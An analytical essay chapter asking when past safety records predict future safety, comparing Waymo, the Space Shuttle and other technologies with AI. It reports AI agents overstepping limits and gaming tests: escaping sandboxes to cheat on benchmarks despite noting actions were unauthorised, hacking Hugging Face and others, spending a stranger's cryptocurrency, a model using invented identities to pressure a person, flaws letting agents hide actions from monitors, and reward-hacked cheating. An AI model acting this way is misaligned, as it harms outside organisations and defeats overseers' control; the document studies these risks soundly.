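### Why this record is better than the Shuttle's

Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, and the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Researchers can therefore calculate the injury rate by counting crashes instead of inferring it from a lack of them. Each crash usually hurts only a few people, so the company and its regulators can learn from it, as people learned from mining accidents.

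The number of miles matters as much as the number of crashes. Infobae reports that Waymo told the federal government about 797 collisions in six months. To judge that figure, one needs to know how far the cars drove and that even slight contact could count as a collision. Waymo could also be compared with human drivers, who covered 222 billion miles in the places and years that the IIHS researchers studied. NASA had no similar fleet to compare the Shuttle with, and its managers rejected the nearest substitute.

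The result has also held up in new data. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers at 7.1 million miles, and the figure is 82% after about 270 million. The newer figure includes cities that were not in the first study, such as Atlanta, where Waymo reports 87% fewer. The IIHS researchers found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but Waymo had barely begun driving there.

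### What could spoil it

However, this record is Waymo's alone, and judging self-driving cars in general by it leaves out the programmes that failed. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures. Uber and Cruise each ended their driverless programmes after a single notorious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

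Waymo's 271 million miles also come from many versions of its software. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the company would probably notice within a few weeks, because its cars drive about four million miles a week. But if a new version made the cars as deadly as human drivers, there would still be only about one death every five or six months, and by then the company might have replaced the software again. A fault can also affect all 4,000 cars at once if they run the same program, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same mistake on the same day.

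It is also unclear whether Waymo's safety record would hold in new conditions. The comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and none of Waymo's cities in the data has much snow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to get hurt. The IIHS researchers warn that they cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow, and the institute's president told reporters that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

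A low crash rate can also hide a warning sign like the Shuttle's scorched O-rings. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. In the statistics, this is one of about 180 injury crashes. It matters more whether the car drove in a way that would have killed the child at a slightly higher speed. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised aggregate safety figures for making such cases look less serious.

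### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

Driverless cars are a fairly easy case, because human drivers kill people often enough that a large fleet can drive enough miles for a comparison. Some systems have to be far safer. Regulators expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In a 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether running software could show that it meets this standard. By the rule of three, the software would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years, and any change to the program would strictly mean starting again.

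Engineers have tried to avoid the long testing that extreme reliability requires by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a thousand hours, and failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing for independence takes about as long as testing for extreme reliability. The Shuttle's joints had a similar flaw. NASA treated the second O-ring as a backup until tests in 1982 convinced its managers that the joint could bend under pressure and leave that ring unable to seal.

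Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper. If a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again is about 50%. A thousand hours of successful tests therefore justify confidence in the next few hours, but not in the next hundred thousand. Similarly, after 81 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another 81 at 82 in 163, or just over 50%.

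Neither paper shows that extreme reliability is impossible. Airliners have depended on flight-control software since the 1980s, and it has very rarely caused a crash. But the engineers who certified it before it carried passengers could not have relied on test hours, so they had to rely on how it was designed and checked, and on knowing in detail how it could fail.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. A developer who tests an AI agent on a million tasks without a serious failure can claim, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in a million. If customers then give it a billion tasks, that bound still allows 3,000 serious failures. The bound also holds only if the customers' tasks resemble the tested ones. The Shuttle's record did not meet that condition for *Challenger*, because no earlier flight had launched with its joints colder than 53°F.

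## What AI's own record shows, 2019–2026

Language models have been in wide use for only a few years, so AI's own safety record is short. It includes an early alarm that now looks excessive, a careful experiment with a fairly reassuring result, and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke into the computers of organisations that were not involved in testing them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

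In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared misuse of the full one, for example to write fake news (Synced, 2019). It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of one size before the next came out. In August, OpenAI (2019) said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version then available, could still change its release plan. It released the full model on 5 November.

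When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. But researchers had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat.

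The fear of GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm. Other organisations had released larger language models since August, which provided a rough comparison group, like the unprepared countries in the Y2K case. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI had said that people would be more likely to misuse such models as their output became more reliable, and that the problems with large models would grow over time. It had not predicted a disaster, and GPT-2's harmlessness does not contradict either claim. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice, saying that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and had to start creating them. The only downside was a nine-month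 wait for the full model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By 2025 the best models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, and many researchers feared that they would help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that medical researchers use to carry genes.

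About half the participants, chosen at random, could only search the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters meant to stop dangerous requests. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%).

The models may still have helped a little. Of the people who had them, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

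This result is better evidence than years without an attack, because the researchers looked directly for the feared effect and had a comparison group. The companies' filters also cannot explain the result, since the models ran without them.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether models help people obtain them. Hong and colleagues think trained biologists may get more out of the same models, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models, and the models they tested are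 now more than a year old.

### Agents that broke into real systems

The 2026 incidents involved AI agents, models that can operate a computer and take many steps towards a goal without asking a person before each one. The most serious began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

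In July the agents got out and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. They obtained limited private data and login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

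The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, but continued. The attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

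On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. That rate comes from hacking exercises and probably overstates the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic contacted the organisations but did not name them publicly, so outsiders can't easily judge how much harm they suffered.

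On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a public website for Australian Medicare statistics. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes four more cases from June, which OpenAI published in October. In one, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it, reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned it. In another, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation's internal system without telling its testers.

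Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an AI security tool took customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of their correspondence from WorkOS, an American technology company. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. The independent researcher who had been testing the tool told WorkOS that the intrusion was accidental and that he had deleted the data.

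No physical injuries have been reported in these cases. The harm so far consists of exposed data, stolen login details, at least one unauthorised payment, and the cost of investigation and repair.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI stopped training its newest models twice in three months, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the second on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

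Those websites do not seem to have been the main reason for the pause, however. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked, after setting teams of agents to try to escape from their test environments and fixing the flaws they found. It also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers raised safety concerns.

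Anthropic's pause was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of his essay in which he says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

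Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to help improve later ones (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its CEO, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). UNN also reports that the company used its delay in training a new model to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

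These pauses were voluntary. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the companies can decide for themselves when to resume.

### Limited, disclosed and answered

An optimist can read 2026 as the culture of safety at work. The accidents were small enough to survive, and the companies disclosed them and then changed their practices. Much of the trouble also came from ordinary carelessness, since several tests had internet access when they were supposed to have none. Better security can fix that without any breakthrough in controlling AI.

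"Limited" is fair for the known cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said that the agents had seen no non-public information on its site, and the Department of Education found no sign of an effect on its website or databases. The number of cases is less clear. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Like Waymo's 797 collisions, that total means little without the number of runs. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

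"Disclosed" is only partly true. The table shows how long the public waited in five of the cases, and who broke the news.

| Incident | Happened | Became public | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| False tip to Philadelphia police by a Claude model | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
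| Three companies hacked by Gemini | May | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Failed attempts on a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce, an outside research group |

Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents had tried to enter the Canadian site. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median delay between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Airlines would learn very little from each other's crashes if reports took ten weeks to appear and usually didn't fully explain the cause.

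The companies responded to the incidents faster than carmakers or lead producers responded to theirs, but they had also missed chances to act earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this was. In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

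No pause at a large company would have protected WorkOS, because the tool that took its data belonged to a lone researcher.

### Why the earlier years count for little

Critics object that the systems keep changing. GPT-2 could write a paragraph about breaking into a company but could not break into one, so its harmless years did not test the agents of 2026. A robotaxi's safety record likewise becomes weaker evidence when its software is updated, but the change in AI has been far larger. The change may also be speeding up. UNN reports that a November METR study found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would without it.

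Newer models do not necessarily behave worse than older ones. During a British government test in the summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. The company says its later models are less likely to do such things. If so, judging them by Mythos 5's record would overstate their danger, just as judging them by GPT-2's would understate it.

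A more worrying possibility is that training itself strengthened the bad behaviour. Developers train agents partly by rewarding high scores, so an agent that cheats undetected is still rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced those attempts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also suggested that successful cheating had earned rewards. If they are right, months of training without visible trouble were making trouble more likely.

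Critics also argue that warnings produced part of the good record. Companies test and restrict their models largely because people warned them of the dangers, so the warnings may be part of the reason there hasn't been a worse disaster. The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support, since it happened when OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. But the agents were also doing hacking exercises, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, so the comparison is not clean. The laboratory trial is evidence against the argument, because novices got little help even from models with the filters off. Warnings probably did more to reduce some dangers than others.

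### Superforecasters and AI experts

Another test of the optimists' view is whether good forecasters share it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's two main groups as experts on the various risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

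Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported that professional forecasters were more optimistic about the future than AI experts.

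Some of the short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
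| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. The four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same general improvement in language models produced all of them. It is safer to treat them as a single surprise, which favours the experts by between two and four to one.

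Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, the experts and the other group were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. This rule is close to pure enumerative induction. It did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, unlike AI test scores, which change quickly.

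The results also provide little direct evidence about catastrophe. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risk. The forecasters underestimated AI's scores on written tests but greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Before the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the core tasks and 12% of those without.

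The superforecasters' reason for giving a low estimate of the danger determines how much their mistake should change it. Those who gave low odds of catastrophe because powerful AI seemed far off have lost part of their reason and should raise the odds. A forecaster who expected powerful AI soon but trusted people to control it would learn more from the incidents of 2026 than from any mathematics score.

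## What the cases share, and whether AI fits the pattern

Whether to trust people to control powerful AI depends partly on how they came to control earlier technologies. The cases suggest five conditions under which a good record supports a prediction:

1. The causes of past safety still operate. The Shuttle's flights in mild weather were poor evidence about a launch in the cold.
2. There were enough trials for the size of the risk in question. Eight decades without nuclear war are too few to show that the yearly risk is tiny.
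3. Failures came small and visible before they could come large. Mine owners could learn from explosions in other people's mines.
4. The effort that produced safety will continue. The ozone layer will recover on schedule only if governments go on enforcing the ban on CFCs.
5. People counted the harms that matter. American road statistics left out the children poisoned by leaded exhaust.

Meeting one condition can sometimes make up for failing another. There is only one ozone layer, so nobody can observe its recovery many times, but chemists understand the reactions well enough to forecast it. Nothing can make up for leaving a harm uncounted, though, because that harm could be any size.

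### The cases scored

The table gives a score for each record as of a date when someone might have used it to predict that the good results would continue. For Y2K, the prediction is that the next widespread software fault will do as little harm as Y2K did. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could change several of them by one step.

| Record | Same causes | Enough trials | Small failures first | Effort continues | Harms counted | Main weakness |
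|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on roads, at work and in the air, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | Accident counts omit slow harms |
| No nuclear war, 2026 | partly | no | partly | partly | yes | Fits any risk up to about 3.6% a year |
| Fewer large wars, 2026 | partly | no | partly | partly | partly | One war could outweigh decades of peace |
| CFCs, 1973 | no | no | no | no | no | Chlorine was building up unnoticed |
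| Ozone layer, 2026 | yes | no | yes | partly | yes | Some regions lack monitoring stations |
| Y2K, 2000 | partly | no | yes | no | partly | The repairs dealt with one known fault |
| Recombinant DNA, 1980 | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | Tests covered laboratory bacteria, not viruses |
| Fewer famine deaths, 2026 | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | War can cut off food |
| Leaded gasoline, 1925 | no | no | partly | no | no | Doctors could not recognise mild poisoning |
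| Space Shuttle, January 1986 | no | no | yes | no | partly | NASA accepted the damage it saw |
| Waymo's cars, June 2026 | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | Too few miles to compare deaths |

Some of these safety records looked equally good from outside. NASA had not lost a Shuttle by the start of 1986, and by June 2026 Waymo's cars had not been to blame for a death. Both the Shuttle and Waymo's cars had shown small faults. But Waymo had enough crashes and miles to measure its injury rate, while NASA had only 24 flights. Small failures protect people only if somebody responds to them, and NASA kept redefining the damage to its O-rings as normal.

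The world has avoided nuclear war and the collapse of the ozone layer. Scientists can measure the ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere and see that it is declining. But nuclear weapons still exist, and nobody can measure how close governments are to using them.

Famines and large wars both kill fewer people than they did in the first half of the twentieth century. Famine deaths have fallen in many countries and for several reasons, including better crops and health care. Peace between the great powers depends on the decisions of a few governments, any one of which could end it.

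The records that concern worldwide disasters have too few trials to support a prediction on their own, because nobody can collect hundreds of them. A prediction that AI will not cause such a disaster therefore has to rest mainly on what makes technologies safe, on early warnings and on continued effort. Optimists and pessimists disagree about all three.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI fits the pattern. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world as much as those did. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

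Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People then start to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to fit. They think that benefits and risks come mainly from use, and that use spreads over decades. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines.

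They expect AI to spread even more slowly in uses where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 ways organisations use statistics to predict how individuals will behave, for example to assess criminals or set insurance prices, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. One reason is that complex models fail in unexpected ways. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor had usually noticed the problem.

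Their main claim about safety is that small, visible failures will come first. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. The sepsis tool partly supports their claim, since people discovered its fault, but only after hospitals had begun using it.

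Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety efforts to continue. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed. Social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so by their own account, important harms may go uncounted in part of the industry. Their analysis excludes military AI.

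The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the claim that risk comes mainly from use, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests and the model mainly responsible was unreleased. However, it might still have been an ordinary failure. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes two rival accounts. In one, hundreds of agents found one another and formed a primitive society. In the other, engineers left software with too many privileges in a badly sealed test environment. If the second is closer to the truth, the remedy is to give each system only the access it needs, as Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend.

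The argument that AI will probably be safe would be stronger if AI agents' failures stayed small as people gave the agents more responsibility, and if known faults stopped recurring after repairs. It would be weaker if a system that had passed every earlier trial caused a serious accident, or if people rapidly adopted AI for dangerous tasks without such trials.

They also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading someone to give to charity would be weak evidence against the second prediction, since people often do that willingly. Persuading an employee to hand over a company's passwords would be a much better test. If AI far surpassed trained people at this kind of persuasion, human oversight would be a weaker safeguard than they assume.

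They later acknowledged, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. They still doubted that it would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

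The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *At a glance* that two case studies published in August 2026 suggest AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. METR, however, found that AI help had nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving. Humans still direct this faster progress, so it is not yet the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind. But if the speed-up keeps growing, it will become harder to call AI progress normal.

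Continued effort may be the weakest part of their case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects look normal so far but was much more worried about cyberattacks and engineered diseases. It argues for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand shocks, over emergency powers to restrict what companies release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. If governments remain reluctant, that resilience will not be in place when people need it.

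In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published in Project Syndicate in 2024, Amar Bhidé argued that AI is changing gradually. He compared it to telephones and vaccines, which developed slowly through the work of many people without central control, rather than to nuclear weapons. Slow change gave people time to notice problems, so his argument bears on whether the causes of past safety still operate. It would be stronger if AI's abilities and uses continued to spread step by step through many firms, and weaker if one laboratory suddenly gained an ability that nobody else could match or defend against.

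A danger can be harder to stop when many people are developing the technology, though. Governments could end CFC production partly because few companies made CFCs, but even a lone researcher's AI tool could break into WorkOS.

### Ridley's competing AIs

Ridley expects AI to be safe for a different reason, which is that many species of AI will hold one another in check. According to the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he told a conference in London that the right pronoun for AI is "them", not "it". Viruses and great white sharks would kill people if they could, he said, but none of them takes over the world because each competes with all other living things. On this view, a single superintelligence with no rivals is as unlikely as an animal with no competitors or predators. In *How we'll prevent an AI apocalypse*, an introduction to a podcast with Ridley, McBride sums up his thesis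 as "Use an AI to catch an AI".

Competition is a proposed cause of safety, so the question is whether it has worked before and would work for AI. Ecological competition usually stops one species from taking over, but it does not protect every species involved. Competition between foxes and wolves does not make rabbits safer. Humans have also come to dominate other species, driving hundreds of vertebrate species to extinction since 1900, and rivalry among those animals did not save them.

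Ridley's view that rivalry forces every species to keep improving creates another difficulty. If AI companies must improve quickly to keep up with one another, none can easily slow down to check that its systems are safe. Competition restrains a would-be tyrant, but it also makes it harder for companies to do the kind of work that made other industries safe.

The Hugging Face attack is an early test of Ridley's picture, and the result is mixed. The attacking agents worked together, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, but they came from one company, so they are weak evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave. Hugging Face did use AI to defend itself, and having many AIs to choose from helped, which supports Ridley. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the most advanced models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to turn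 to Chinese ones.

Ridley's case would gain support if AIs from different makers regularly detected and stopped one another's attacks, and if no developer pulled far ahead of the others. It would lose support if rival systems cooperated against the people who run them, or if attackers improved faster than defenders.

### Yudkowsky on safety that does not carry over

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan asked why AI frightened Yudkowsky more than other possible disasters. In *So Far*, a reply that Caplan posted, Yudkowsky granted that "Technology Has Been Good for a nice long time". But he compared relying on that record to seeing an asteroid on course for the earth and expecting it to miss because living standards have always risen. He was using mechanism-based induction against the optimists, arguing that when people understand a cause, they should trust it over a trend.

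His forecast has three steps. An intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so it will not automatically be kind. Whatever its goal, it would benefit from gaining resources and from hiding its intentions until nobody could stop it. AI may also become much more capable than people very quickly. He concluded that AI will be dangerous unless people solve the problem in advance.

He used three comparisons to explain why this would be hard:

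- Building a rocket puts far greater stress on materials than building a bridge, so methods that are good enough for bridges are not good enough for rockets. Methods that keep today's AI safe may likewise fail with a much more capable system.
- Engineers can't fully test a probe to Neptune on earth, and they can't repair it in flight if the antenna that receives their commands fails. A superhuman AI might similarly prevent people from correcting it.
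- Designers of secret codes must assume that clever opponents are looking for weaknesses. A badly designed AI could look for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

The rocket analogy is an argument that the causes of past safety would not carry over to AI, and the probe analogy that failures would not start small. Yudkowsky also complained that people trying to build human-level AI checked their work less carefully than engineers check an ordinary bridge.

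The asteroid comparison assumes too much. Astronomers trust the law of gravity because many observations confirm it, while nobody has observed a system of the kind Yudkowsky describes. He admitted that the causes would not and should not seem so clear to many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that AI will keep growing more capable, but they dispute that capability must lead to power. They think people can use audits, limits on access and automatic shutdown devices to prevent such a system from gaining power.

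An imaginary example shows why concealment matters. Suppose that 10% of new systems have an obvious fault, such as taking orders too literally, and another 1% have a dangerous aim that they hide. Every system must pass five trials of increasing importance, and each trial misses an obvious fault 20% of the time. About 1 in 3,000 of the systems with obvious faults would pass all five, but all the systems with hidden aims would. Systems with hidden aims would then make up about 1.1% of those that passed, up from 1% before the trials.

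Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a model hiding a dangerous aim is an engineering problem people can solve, partly because developers can inspect the model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Researchers could test this by deliberately training models to hide bad aims and asking a separate team to find them. If the team kept finding them reliably as models became more capable, the optimists' case would be much stronger. Yudkowsky's case would be much stronger if the team succeeded with weaker models but failed with stronger ones.

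The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not hide their intentions well, since some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised. This is good news about present systems but weaker evidence about future ones, because Yudkowsky argues that more capable systems would know to hide their intentions.

He also listed developments that could lead to a good outcome, including a sharp change in how people talk about the problem and act on it. There has been some change, such as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But the pauses were short and voluntary, so they are modest evidence that the effort will continue.

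Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that a good outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising". The title of the book he published with Soares in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much less hedged. It implies that people would get no chance to learn from a first mistake, which mainly contradicts the idea that small failures would come before large ones. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that people can survive the failures of present systems, but they cannot test a claim about the first superhuman system. Assessing that claim in time to act on the answer requires evidence about what would cause the disaster, such as whether safety methods keep working as models improve.

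### Nielsen on discovery as the hazard

Nielsen (2026) thinks a perfectly obedient AI could be just as dangerous. His example in *Which Future?* is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen treats this as a case of excellent scientists missing a deadly possibility that already existed in nature. An AI that greatly accelerated science would find more such possibilities, including some that people could misuse.

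He doubts that safeguards inside AI models can prevent this, because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. Gene therapy, for example, requires viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, but warned that further training could undo this protection. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available language model for only a few hundred dollars, making it much more helpful for producing dangerous viruses.

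Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also gives what he considers the best reply to his own argument, which is that people have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose. Examples include the response to the ozone hole and the non-proliferation treaty for nuclear weapons. For every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame. Elsewhere he notes that technology has given individuals much more power to do harm over the past four centuries, yet violence between people has fallen. One common explanation, he says, is that institutions and shared norms improved even faster.

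He objects that this approach assumes AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Suppose a dangerous discovery comes along every 20 years and people take 22 years to deal with it, roughly the time from the CFC warning to the end of most production in developed countries. On average, about one danger would be unresolved at any time. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent and the response took just as long, there would be about 11. To get back to one, people would have to respond in just over two years.

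Nielsen therefore disputes whether the effort that produced safety can keep up with new dangers. Clark (2026), who works in the industry, partly supports him in *Import AI 458*. Clark wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it together, but that without an agreement companies are developing it at "breakneck" speed. Nielsen's worry would ease if defences against newly discovered dangers arrived before the means to misuse them, and grow if defences fell further behind. Biologists could already measure part of this delay by timing the development and distribution of protection against a new virus.

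### Why arguing about conditions can help

Nobody can observe whether AI belongs with ten dangerous technologies, a hundred major inventions or a dozen extinct human species, so each side can pick the group that suits it and keep it whatever happens. Pessimists can also dismiss any precedent by saying that future AI will be different, because they can give a system nobody has built whatever properties their argument needs. It is harder to do this if they have to say which condition fails for AI and what that failure would look like.

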